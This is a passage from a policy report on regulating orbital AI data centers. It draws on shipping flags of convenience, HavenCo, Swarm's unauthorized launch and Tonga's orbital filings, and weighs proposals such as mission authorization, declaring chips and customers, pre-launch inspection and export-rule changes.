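Governments regained some control by inspecting ships in port. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tons of oil. Four years later, fourteen European governments agreed in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding to inspect foreign ships against common standards. Their inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. The members also put each flag state on a white, grey or black list according to its ships' record, and inspect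 ships from low-ranked states more often. Delays cost owners money, which gives owners a reason to avoid the worst registries.

This pressure has changed how Panama runs its registry. Lloyd's List reports that while Panama was on the Grey List, it imposed age limits on ships and removed tankers that carried Iranian oil in breach of sanctions. The Maritime Executive reports that Panama has since returned to the White List after screening new ships more strictly and improving its own inspections, though it lost about 5% of its tonnage. The largest open registries now do well by the industry's own measures. In MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the top five have at most one negative mark on 19 criteria, which include port inspection records. An association of shipowners, who benefit from open registries, produces the table, but the inspection records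 come from governments.

Port inspection works only on ships that need the inspectors' ports. Tankers carrying sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil sail to countries that will accept them, and some repeatedly switch flags or use fake registrations. The International Maritime Organization is preparing guidelines on registration, partly in response to such fraud, but UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) notes that they won't be mandatory.

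An AI company, like a shipowner, would have an incentive to look for a cheap and lenient registry. It would have fewer to choose from, because only a launching state can register a satellite. But other governments could not inspect the satellite later, as they inspect ships in port, because it never comes back. The closest substitute is inspection before launch. This would work better for a constellation than for a single satellite, because inspectors would see new satellites every year as the operator replaced old ones.

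### HavenCo

In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs put servers on Sealand, a wartime antiaircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent country. The entrepreneurs' company, HavenCo, planned to run a "data haven" where customers could keep material beyond the reach of other countries' courts. It would host online casinos, pornography and corporate records, but not spam or child pornography.

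*Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann 2012) gives the fullest account of what followed. HavenCo's founders had forecast annual revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year, but the company attracted only about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. Its fiber-optic provider went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which cut HavenCo off for two months. Its backup satellite link carried 128 kilobits per second, a speed at which sending a one-terabyte AI model would have taken about two years.

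HavenCo also had trouble with its hosts, the Bates family. In 2002 they refused to let it stream films to customers without the studios' permission, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, complained that the company had more restrictions than an American internet provider. The family took over the business that November, and Lackey says they broke the terms of the deal within days and kept his computers. Roy Bates's son Michael disputes this and says he also put a lot of time into HavenCo for almost no return. *Sealand and HavenCo Part II* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011) reports that the company was running its service from London by 2006. Its website went offline in 2008.

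No government shut HavenCo down. Britain had extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve in 1987, so it already claimed jurisdiction over Sealand when the company started, but it never used that jurisdiction. HavenCo's failure is therefore weak evidence on whether a determined government could close a data haven. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu attribute the failure to governments' power over the banks and other businesses HavenCo relied on. Grimmelmann considers this explanation incomplete and argues that HavenCo also suffered from too little law, because no independent court could hold the Bates family to its contract with the company.

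The evidence fits both explanations. Gambling companies that wanted to take payments in a country usually had to incorporate there, and once they had, they tended to rent servers there too. A company that moved only its records to Sealand gained nothing, because a court at home could jail its managers for refusing to produce them. The same would be true of an AI company that moved its chips to orbit but kept its managers, bank accounts and customers on the ground.

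In 1967 Britain acted against pirate radio by targeting the stations' dependence on support from shore. Parliament made it a crime for British people to supply the stations, work for them or advertise on them, rather than having the ships and platforms seized. Most of the stations closed within weeks.

HavenCo is a less useful guide to whether orbital data centers will find customers. Lackey estimated that its service cost ten times as much as comparable hosting on land, so customers had to value legal protection highly. If launch costs fell far enough, orbital data centers could sell computing at a competitive price, and most of their customers wouldn't care about escaping the law. A developer that trained models for its own use wouldn't need outside customers.

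Lackey, one of HavenCo's founders, told *Wired* in 2000 that within ten years the company would have servers "on ships, on the moon, and on orbiting satellites".

### The Del Complex barge

In 2023 a company calling itself Del Complex announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, a floating AI data center for international waters. Each barge would carry 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a permanent population and a private security force. The Tom's Hardware article *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* reported the plan as genuine, including its aim of escaping "hastily drafted government regulation".

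It was an art project. Data Center Dynamics credits Vice's technology site, Motherboard, with tracing it to Sterling Crispin, an artist and programmer. The pictures were altered photographs of the *Estrella del Mar III*, a floating power plant that Siemens Energy built for the Dominican Republic, according to Techopedia.

The proposal was also physically implausible. Data Center Dynamics estimated that the barge would need 100 megawatts, but that figure seems to be based on 10,000 of Nvidia's eight-chip servers. Ten thousand individual chips would need about 10 megawatts. Solar panels at sea level average perhaps 50 watts per square meter over day and night, so even 10 megawatts would take about 200,000 square meters of panels, or 28 soccer fields. Del Complex later added gas turbines to the design, which would have made the barge dependent on fuel deliveries.

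Companies build floating data centers for reasons other than escaping a state's reach. Nautilus built a six-megawatt one in California and connected it by cable to the Port of Stockton, according to Data Center Dynamics. Because the barge is docked in California, it is subject to California law. Supporters emphasize cheap cooling and construction times of two to three years, compared with five to eight for large sites on land, according to MarineLink.

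Del Complex is not evidence of how AI companies behave, because no AI company was involved. But it does illustrate that power is one of the main practical obstacles to computing outside any country's territory. A barge far from shore needs fuel, whereas a satellite generates its own electricity, though it needs a rocket to reach orbit.

### Swarm's launch from India

Swarm Technologies, a California startup, wanted to use satellites a quarter the size of a standard ten-centimeter cube to provide cheap communications. In December 2017 the FCC refused to authorize the first four because they might be too small to track reliably, which would make it hard for other operators to avoid them. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018 on an Indian government rocket.

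The FCC discovered the launch and began an investigation. Swarm admitted to it only after the FCC found out, according to the FCC (2018). The investigation also uncovered unauthorized tests with weather balloons and ground equipment. In December, Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and follow a five-year compliance plan. It also had to send the FCC reports before each launch for three years (Fortune, 2018).

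Launching from India didn't put Swarm beyond American law, because its managers were in California and it needed the FCC's permission to build a business. Swarm then went through the normal process, and the FCC licensed 150 of its satellites in 2019. SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

An American AI company that launched from abroad without permission would be as exposed to penalties as Swarm was, and its satellites would be much harder to overlook. Swarm's were small enough to travel as extra cargo on someone else's launch, while an AI1 satellite would weigh about five tons. A fine like Swarm's $900,000 would be a weaker deterrent, because it is about a fifth of the cost of one AI1-sized satellite in Forethought's median scenario, but losing future licences would hurt the company far more than the fine.

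Speed is a more serious difference. Eleven months passed between Swarm's launch and its settlement, but the delay did little harm because its satellites only exchanged short messages. In that time, a few dozen AI1 satellites with fast enough links could finish several training runs above California's threshold. A later penalty would not undo those runs, especially if the developer had already released the model weights.

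### Tonga's orbital slots

A government has to file an operator's plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) before the operator can secure international priority for its frequencies. This filing is separate from registering the satellite and doesn't give the government jurisdiction over the satellite. But it does let a country without rockets or satellites sell operators the filings they need.

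In 1985 the company of Mats Nilson, an American satellite entrepreneur, lost FCC permission to use two positions in geostationary orbit because it didn't have enough money committed to build the satellites. The ITU accepted filings from governments at no charge and didn't ask for proof of funds. Nilson saw an opportunity and began lobbying Tonga's king in 1987, and in March 1990 the country of about 100,000 people claimed sixteen positions. That was nearly 9% of the 180 then thought to be available worldwide, according to *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (van Fossen, 1999).

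After protests from established operators, Tonga kept six orbital positions and later added three. Its agent was Tongasat, a private company in which the king's daughter held the largest stake. Tongasat leased positions to Rimsat, an Indiana company incorporated on the Caribbean island of Nevis, which filled them with cheap Russian satellites. Van Fossen calls this a flag of convenience in space because Tonga had no effective control over the satellites or their owners.

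Tonga's claims to orbital positions didn't protect the companies that relied on them. Indonesia moved a satellite into one of the positions in 1992, and Tonga later accused it of jamming signals there. In 1995 the Russian operators took over two Rimsat satellites that they controlled from a ground station in Russia. The operators said Rimsat was fifteen months behind on its payments, while Rimsat's bankruptcy trustee said the company had paid for the satellites in full. An American federal court tried to block the takeover, but the Russians denied that it had jurisdiction and told Rimsat's customers to sign new contracts or lose their service. Tongasat then made a deal with the new Russian operator.

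Rimsat's contract and favorable court ruling couldn't undo the takeover because the Russians controlled the ground station. An AI company that runs its models in someone else's orbital data center could lose a dispute the same way if the operator's government wouldn't enforce foreign judgments.

Other companies looked for favorable governments in the 1990s. Van Fossen reports that GE Americom, a large American operator, turned from the FCC to Gibraltar for help getting twelve orbital positions, and that Orion Asia Pacific used the Marshall Islands to avoid American rules, including limits on foreign ownership. These cases match the concern about orbital computing more closely than Tonga's venture does, because established companies were deliberately avoiding a stricter regulator.

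SpaceX also filed plans through Tonga, in October 2023, for 29,988 satellites at altitudes of 350 to 614 kilometers, according to de Selding's *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network, using Kingdom of Tonga as regulatory home*. The ITU's website at first named only Tonga, according to Kan's *Starlink Upgrade Incoming?* (2023). SpaceX remained subject to American regulation and still needed the FCC's permission to use W-band frequencies on its Starlink satellites. The FCC granted that permission in January 2026 in its *Authorization and Order* (2026).

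### Rwanda's 327,320 satellites

In September 2021 Rwanda asked the ITU to reserve frequencies for 327,320 satellites in low orbit. Its space agency said it wanted to keep future launches possible and make the country a center for the African space industry, according to The New Times. Rwanda was working with E-Space, a company founded by Greg Wyler, the American entrepreneur who had earlier started OneWeb. Neither Rwanda nor Wyler has said that the aim was to avoid a stricter regulator, so the filing is evidence only that a small state will sponsor a huge system.

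The filing proposed far more than E-Space had built. Advanced Television's *Wyler now involved with 400,000+ satellites* (2023) reports that the company launched three demonstration satellites in May 2022 and said mass production would begin in 2023. The satellite counts in the filing's description are also inconsistent. Fourmilab's *Rwanda Files to Operate 327,320 Satellite Constellation* (2021) quotes it as having 27 groups of orbits, all but one with 12,960 satellites. Those 26 groups alone would contain 336,960 satellites, more than the stated total of 327,320.

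ITU rules give Rwanda until September 2028 to bring the frequencies into use. To keep its full claim, it would need a tenth of its planned satellites in orbit two years later, which is more than twice the number of satellites active in May 2026. Many other filings are equally doubtful. *One million (paper) satellites* (Wright and Falle, 2025) counts more than a million satellites in plans submitted to the ITU over six years. It concludes that either many of these will launch and cause environmental problems, or companies and governments are inflating their numbers.

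An orbital computing company could probably find a government willing to file for it as easily as Tonga's customers did. Those customers gained geostationary positions, which were valuable because they were scarce. The company would gain less from a filing because laser links need no frequency rights, and it would still need a rocket to reach orbit.

### How much weight these cases can bear

These cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. HavenCo and Swarm are well known because journalists found them dramatic, while a company that chose a lenient regulator and had no trouble would attract little attention. There is also no record of companies that considered moving abroad and dropped the idea on their lawyers' advice. We therefore can't use the proportion of these attempts that failed to estimate how likely an AI company would be to succeed.

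Shipping deserves the most weight because it involves thousands of owners over a century. It is strong evidence that many companies will choose lenient registries when doing so is cheap and lawful. HavenCo's failure is harder to interpret, since its high prices, poor connections and quarrels with its host could each have ruined it without any legal pressure. The Swarm case shows that the United States can punish an American company for an unauthorized foreign launch, but not what it could do to a company with no American staff or customers.

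None of these cases involved a major power protecting its own AI developers. They also offer little reassurance about harms that happen quickly. European governments agreed on joint port inspections only after decades of flags of convenience and a series of accidents. They had time to learn from those accidents because no single shipwreck did irreparable harm. Governments might have less time to respond if a model trained in orbit caused a catastrophe.

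## Proposals for governing computing in orbit

Orbital computing is still small enough for governments to write rules for it before anything goes wrong, which they failed to do for shipping. Companies, lawyers, think tanks and the US government have suggested changes, but many would regulate satellites or data rather than AI.

| Proposal | What it would govern | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
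| Digital flag state | Data | The state of registry, and any country whose data rules it would displace |
| Mission authorization | Satellites, possibly including their computing | The Commerce Department for a voluntary scheme, Congress for a compulsory one |
| Declaring chips, capacity and customers | AI compute | Probably Congress |
| Inspecting and sealing chips before launch | AI compute | The launching state, and China too for an international agreement |
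| New export definitions | AI chips | The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), or Congress |
| Broader technical review | Satellites only | The FCC or Congress |
| Competition measures | Companies, including AI developers that need launches | US federal agencies |
| Work in the UN space committee | Satellites only, so far | All its members |
| US-China AI dialogue | AI | Both governments |

### The digital flag state

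In Bloomberg Law, the Aetherflux executive Joseph Yaffe proposes that regulators treat a satellite as the territory of the country that licensed it, for both privacy and export law. Other countries' data rules would apply at the ground stations, where data enters and leaves. Between ground stations, the data would be subject only to the law of the licensing country, or "digital flag state". To qualify, an operator would have to prove that nobody had tampered with the hardware by providing cryptographic attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about its condition with a built-in key.

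This would help most with data localization. If India's central bank accepted that a satellite registered in India counted as being in India, a payment company could keep its records there. India could decide that for itself, but the United States can't decide for the EU that European privacy law stops applying once data reaches a satellite. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Space-based Data Centers*, an article from a technology industry policy group, raises the same doubt about whether the EU would treat the country that licenses a satellite as the data's location.

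The best objection to Yaffe's rule is that it would take away protection people already have. The GDPR protects European customers wherever a company processes their data, and the rule would suspend that protection in orbit and reward operators for choosing a lenient registry. Attestation doesn't solve this, since it can show that the hardware is intact but not that the owner is using the data lawfully. A more modest version could work, in which governments accept the state of registry as the data's location for localization rules but keep the laws that apply to the company or the customer wherever the data is.

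Yaffe also wants the hardware to make electronic access by "foreign actors" impossible. Taken literally, this rule would exclude any satellite whose operator rents computing to foreign customers, so it would suit a bank or an army better than a commercial cloud provider.

LaRivee and Petit instead want Congress to pass a law on how companies store, process and transfer American data outside US jurisdiction. The law could apply in orbit regardless of who registered the satellite, but they don't expect anything as strong as the GDPR.

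### Mission authorization

No US agency licenses computing in orbit, and US policymakers have argued for more than a decade about which agency should license new space activities of this kind. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) recounts the failed attempts to settle the question. Congress asked the Obama administration for a plan in 2015, and the administration chose the Transportation Department. Republicans in Congress preferred the Commerce Department, and a bill to give it the role nearly passed in 2018. In 2023 the Biden administration sent Congress a proposal just before a House committee took up a different bill, and the effort stalled again.

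The Trump administration is now going ahead without Congress. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) proposes a voluntary "Space Commerce Certification". An American company would describe its satellites and how it planned to use them. The office would pass the application to the departments of War and State, NASA, the FAA and the FCC. The company would get an answer within 120 days, or 180 if the agencies disagreed.

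Orbital data centers are on the office's list of activities that may need "more focused commitments", so the process could in principle deal with AI. It starts from a presumption of approval, however. The Commerce Secretary could refuse only if the applicant seemed unlikely to keep its commitments, or if the mission posed a danger to national security, foreign relations, international obligations or safety that no condition could fix. An agency that wanted to add a condition would have to explain in writing

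- that the risk is specific and compelling,
- that the condition would be effective against it,
- that the government can't already deal with the risk, and
- that nothing less restrictive would do.

The proposal doesn't list models or customers among the information applicants would provide. Applicants would describe the satellites' "physical form and composition", which might reveal the chips, and attest that the satellites aren't weapons. One application could cover a whole constellation, even if the company launched it over many years. A certified company would have to tell the government about changes in ownership or control. This may be the most useful provision for export control, though an incidental one, because it would reveal some sales in orbit that current export rules miss.

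The Office of Space Commerce picked four companies for a pilot phase in November and published a draft application form, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page. Its *SCC "Frequently Asked Questions"* suggests that a finished certification would probably include recommended best practices, which are much weaker than binding conditions.

The main objection is that the office lacks the legal power to carry out this plan. Dunstan (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, supports light regulation of new space activities and likes much of the plan. But he argues that Congress has authorized the Commerce Department to license only Earth imaging, and that an executive order can't create a new regulatory system. The office replies that its existing duty to promote the space industry gives it enough authority for a voluntary scheme. That is a fair answer, but a company with something to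 hide could decline to apply. Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026) reports that the office's director, Taylor Jordan, told a House hearing in July that filling the gap completely may take a new law.

Dunstan also worries about a secret review like the one for arms exports, in which officials can block a company without giving reasons. The office would explain a refusal, and the company could ask for reconsideration within 21 days, but only from the Commerce Secretary, who would have made the original decision. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that the certification could add to the red tape it is supposed to cut (*Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, 2026). Companies would still need FAA and FCC licences, so this could happen unless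 those agencies drop some of their own checks.

Congress has not yet passed a mission authorization law. As of the July hearing, Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, had not decided whether one was necessary. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said "we need to" find a solution. The Disruptive Competition Project asks that any bill prevent flags of convenience, apply the rules for activities on the ground to the same activities in space, allow exceptions where a rule can't be enforced there, and put a single regulator in charge.

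The request to extend terrestrial rules to space matters most for AI, because any future federal rule on data centers or models would then cover satellites automatically. The exceptions for rules that are impractical in orbit, such as inspection requirements, could undo much of this. Congress could reduce that risk by allowing an exception only if the operator offered a substitute, such as sealed meters.

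### One licence condition, from application to sanction

A condition requiring operators to declare their chips, capacity and customers would address AI more directly than anything in the FCC's Starmind order. The idea comes from compute governance on the ground, where Sastry and colleagues discussed an international register of AI chips. The Commerce Department's plan includes a way to apply it in orbit, because the FCC could waive its debris rules for a company that obtained a certification and complied with it.

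Suppose an American startup applies to launch 300 satellites, each with the rack of 72 Rubin chips planned for AI1. It declares 21,600 chips, 36 megawatts of computing power and a training capacity of 750 exaflops. BIS reviews the application and asks for an annual report that lists the chips in service and every customer that rents more than 12 million TPP, the limit in its rule on remote access. BIS can argue that the government has no other way to get this information, since no export rule makes a company report chips it launches from the United States. The Commerce Secretary agrees, and the FCC makes the annual report a condition of the startup's radio licence.

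A year later, the startup reports two large customers and 200 satellites in orbit carrying 14,400 chips. Officials compare the report with the launch company's cargo lists and Nvidia's sales records. If Nvidia sold the startup 18,000 chips, the startup has to account for the other 3,600. They could be in a warehouse awaiting launch, or the startup could have resold them to a buyer who couldn't get a licence. Customers are harder to check, because one customer could rent through several shell companies and keep each below the limit. The condition would have to require the startup to identify its customers' ultimate owners, as chip exporters already do.

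If the startup left a large Chinese customer out of its report, the Office of Space Commerce could demand a correction and, if it didn't get one, revoke the certification. It couldn't impose a fine, so it would need the FCC to act, and the FCC probably couldn't. The proposal lets the FCC enforce only commitments that serve its own legal interests, and an unreported customer causes no radio interference or debris.

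The FCC has recently been strict about the limits of its authority. Reflect Orbital's first mirror satellite, Earendil-1, drew objections about its effects on astronomy, wildlife and aviation. Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) explains that the FCC declined to settle those objections because a radio licence gave it no general power over the satellite's other activities. The FCC would have trouble explaining why a radio licence gave it power over an AI company's dealings with its customers.

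The FAA has a stronger legal basis, because its payload review covers national security and foreign policy. It could refuse to let the startup launch more satellites. That would be a severe penalty, but it would take effect slowly because the satellites already in orbit would keep working.

Congress could fix the scheme by making the declaration compulsory and giving one agency the power to fine operators or order them to shut down their computers. The FCC is unlikely to do this on its own. Its July rules replaced case-by-case review with standard applications, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 2)*, and the FCC describes "bright-line criteria" for deciding when an application serves the public interest. Those changes make it harder to justify a custom condition for one AI company, but Congress could still add a few questions about chips and customers to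 the standard application.

A startup that moves to a country that doesn't require a declaration gains little if it still launches on Starship from Texas, because the FAA can also review foreign payloads on American rockets. To avoid the declaration, it would need a rocket from a country outside the scheme.

For now, giving up Starship to escape an annual reporting requirement would cost an operator far more than complying. If Starship flights sold for $100 per kilogram and other rockets stayed at today's rate of about $1,500, launching a gigawatt of Forethought's satellites would cost $4.1 billion on Starship and $61.5 billion on other rockets. The danger would come later, if China or another country built a cheap reusable rocket and sold launches without asking about chips or customers. An operator that used that rocket and Chinese chips would be outside American launch and export controls.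 The countries where it sold its services could still require a declaration before letting it into their markets, but that wouldn't affect a developer that trained models only for its own government.

### Inspecting and sealing chips before launch

Declarations need to be verified, which for a satellite means counting the chips and sealing meters inside it at the factory. The attestation Yaffe proposes would do part of this, but he intends it to protect data, and the operator would provide the evidence.

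The United States could require inspections for every satellite launched from its territory, including those of foreign companies. An agreement that also covered Chinese satellites would need China's consent, which would be harder to get if the satellites had military uses.

The practical objection is volume. At full size, Starmind would need 200,000 new satellites a year, and opening each one would hold up the launches. Inspectors could instead choose satellites at random just before loading. If the operator had tampered with the meters on 1% of a year's satellites, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 would be

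1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

That is about one inspection per working day, which is manageable. But random checks often miss a small number of cheats. With fast enough links, 39 AI1 satellites could exceed California's training threshold in a month. If only those 39 had false meters, a sample of 300 would catch one of them about 6% of the time. Inspectors would also need other evidence, such as chip sales records or a tip from an employee.

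### Export definitions and foreign investment

Yaffe's flag-state rule would also establish that data on an American satellite isn't exported when the satellite passes over another country. This might reassure a cautious bank, but it wouldn't close the larger gap in the export rules. An American company could still sell an Emirati buyer a satellite already in orbit without the licence required for the same chips on the ground.

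BIS could close that gap by amending its definition of an export to include any transfer of a satellite's ownership or control to a buyer who would need a licence for the chips on board. Satellite makers could object that foreign customers would turn to Chinese suppliers, but those customers already face the licence requirement on the ground, so the change would only remove an accidental exemption. It would not cover renting access to the chips, which BIS could address if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act.

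LaRivee and Petit also want the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks, to extend its reviews to American space companies and their data partnerships. Gulf funds reportedly bought $15 to $17 billion of SpaceX's shares when the company went public at a valuation of just under $1.8 trillion. That is less than 1% of the company, too little to give the funds control. Reviews would be more useful for a startup in which one foreign fund held a large stake and a board seat.

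### Broader technical review

*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* reports that the Secure World Foundation told the FCC that orbital data centers need "robust technical review". The foundation wants regulators to look beyond radio interference to the effects of more frequent launches, of satellites burning up in the atmosphere, and of so many bright objects on astronomy. Gohd reported in *'Reckless' space-based data centers lack environmental review, drawing criticism* (2026) that other environmental and scientific groups made a similar demand in July. These demands concern the satellites themselves, so a review could find that a constellation was safe for the ozone layer without examining what its AI models could do.

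In reply, SpaceX promises to start with far fewer satellites than the maximum, measure their effects and adjust before it expands. It is also developing ways to time some reentries so that scientists can observe them. It points out that the FCC has already considered the aluminum oxide from burning satellites, relying in part on two studies begun by the European Space Agency that found a negligible effect compared with other human activities. But the FCC made that judgment when it licensed 7,500 Starlink satellites, fewer than a hundredth of the number it has now approved.

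SpaceX also says the FCC need not review the effects of launches because the FAA already does. That argument weakened on July 30, when the FAA proposed to waive requirements under 13 environmental laws for commercial launch licences, including the law that requires environmental studies. If the FAA adopts the rule, each agency could leave the review to the other. The FCC could answer most of the criticism by tying a review to its own deadlines, for example by requiring one before SpaceX goes beyond 100,000 satellites. This would turn the company's promise of gradual deployment into an obligation.

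### Competition

Tokos, at the Brookings Institution think tank in Washington, worries mainly about SpaceX's dominance in launches and satellite communications. She proposes a task force of federal agencies to examine the market, the environmental effects and whether companies' technical claims are realistic. She also wants regulators to take anticompetitive behavior seriously and to work with other countries. LaRivee and Petit also call for a review of whether SpaceX could become a monopoly in infrastructure the military can't do without.

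A task force can't stop SpaceX from delaying a rival's launch. It could also do harm if it led to restrictions that slowed Starship, since no other company is close to offering launches as cheap. A narrower remedy would be a condition requiring SpaceX to give rival computing companies the same prices and launch priority as its own satellites, with a quick way to settle disputes. An AI developer that ran its models on its own satellites would then depend less on a competitor's decisions. The condition wouldn't regulate how safely that developer trained its models, and more launch customers would mean more operators to supervise.

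Amazon, Google and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says donations don't influence its findings. The problem Tokos describes would exist no matter who paid for the research.

### The UN space committee and the US-China AI dialogue

The United Nations space committee makes decisions by consensus, so the United States, which has already said that new treaties are unnecessary, can block any binding rule on orbital computing. A voluntary standard is more realistic. The working group that is designing a form for states to report their space activities could add a line for a satellite's computing power. Even this would depend on states reporting honestly, and the committee has little expertise in AI because it deals with space. LaRivee and Petit think the State Department should push international bodies to take up space data, but they note that the United States would first have to return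 to forums it has withdrawn from.

China and the United States could agree on more between themselves, because they have nearly all the planned satellites. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The two governments could use these to notify each other of new orbital computing capacity, or to explain a sudden failure that might look like an attack. Each could check figures it didn't trust by counting the other's launches and measuring its solar arrays, so a large understatement would be hard to hide. A promise about which models the satellites ran would be much harder to check.

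### A say and a share for countries without launchers

Most countries have no rockets and take no part in these talks. An essay in The Space Review argues that orbit belongs to everyone, and that a few companies from rich countries are filling it before others can use it. It proposes a moratorium on large orbital data centers until there is an international framework in which developing countries have a real say.

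The essay argues that buying computing from the satellites' owners would not be enough for these countries. During the conflict between Iran and the United States, commercial satellite companies gave in to pressure from Washington and stopped selling images of the region. A country that ran its hospitals or tax office on an American or Chinese constellation could lose its computing in the same way. This is a strong argument about AI as well as satellites, though the country would be almost as exposed if it rented chips in a data center in Virginia.

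SpaceX calculates that its full constellation would occupy 0.005% of the volume between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers, leaving plenty of room for several systems of similar size. To get this figure, it drew a tube one kilometer wide around each orbit and added up the volumes. The figure doesn't measure how often other satellites would have to cross those tubes and risk a collision. It also averages over all orbits, whereas the companies are competing for the dawn-dusk ones.

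A moratorium is unlikely, because the launching countries would have to accept it and the Outer Space Treaty lets them use space without anyone's permission. A guaranteed share is less far-fetched. In 1988 the International Telecommunication Union adopted a plan that reserved geostationary positions and frequencies for every member, whether or not it had satellites. Low orbits are harder to divide because satellites in them don't stay over one country, but governments could reserve some of the best dawn-dusk orbits for latecomers. They could also ask operators for guaranteed computing time.

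Countries without rockets have some power to bargain for a share, because they license the dishes and ground stations on their territory and decide who may sell services there. A small country that demanded a share on its own would probably lose the service, but twenty countries acting together, with hundreds of millions of customers, might succeed.

### The case for waiting

Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, thinks heavy rules would hand the industry to other countries. In his statement on the July rules, published by the FCC, he wrote that the United States must be "the best place to launch, operate, and license". He has also said that "every day matters" and that delays could help China's state-backed networks, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Commercial Space Federation, an industry group, praised the July rules for "reducing regulatory burdens", according to Breaking Defense's *FCC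 approves satellite spectrum license streamlining* (2026). The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, wants mission authorization to take 60 days, with supervision based on companies' own certifications and few requirements for particular missions.

The threat to move abroad is more convincing from a small company than from SpaceX, which would have to leave behind its launch sites and government contracts. Industry is also divided about it. The Disruptive Competition Project wants Congress to prevent flags of convenience, and TechFreedom wrote to a Senate subcommittee about the same loophole in 2021. Carr's concern about speed is a much better argument against slow licensing than against an annual declaration, which wouldn't delay any launch.

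A better reason to wait is that there is very little to regulate. The largest AI chip known to have worked in orbit draws less than a kilowatt. Nobody knows which designs will succeed, and rules written for Google's tight clusters might make no sense for SpaceX's rings. The Office of Space Commerce says that writing rules for every new activity now would be impractical, and that it would learn more from real applications. Delay also matters less in orbit than on the ground, because operators expect to replace their satellites about every five years. A rule for new satellites would cover almost the whole fleet within that time, while a data center building can last for decades.

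Waiting also creates problems, because nobody can add a sealed meter to a satellite already in orbit. Companies will also design factories and sign contracts around what the rules allow, and will resist changing them later. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring declarations from the start and inspections only once an operator's satellites passed a certain total power. Ten megawatts, or about 83 AI1 satellites, would be a reasonable threshold because satellite images reliably reveal data centers on the ground at roughly that size. Starcloud would have to file a short form for its first satellite, and SpaceX would have time to prepare its factory for inspectors.
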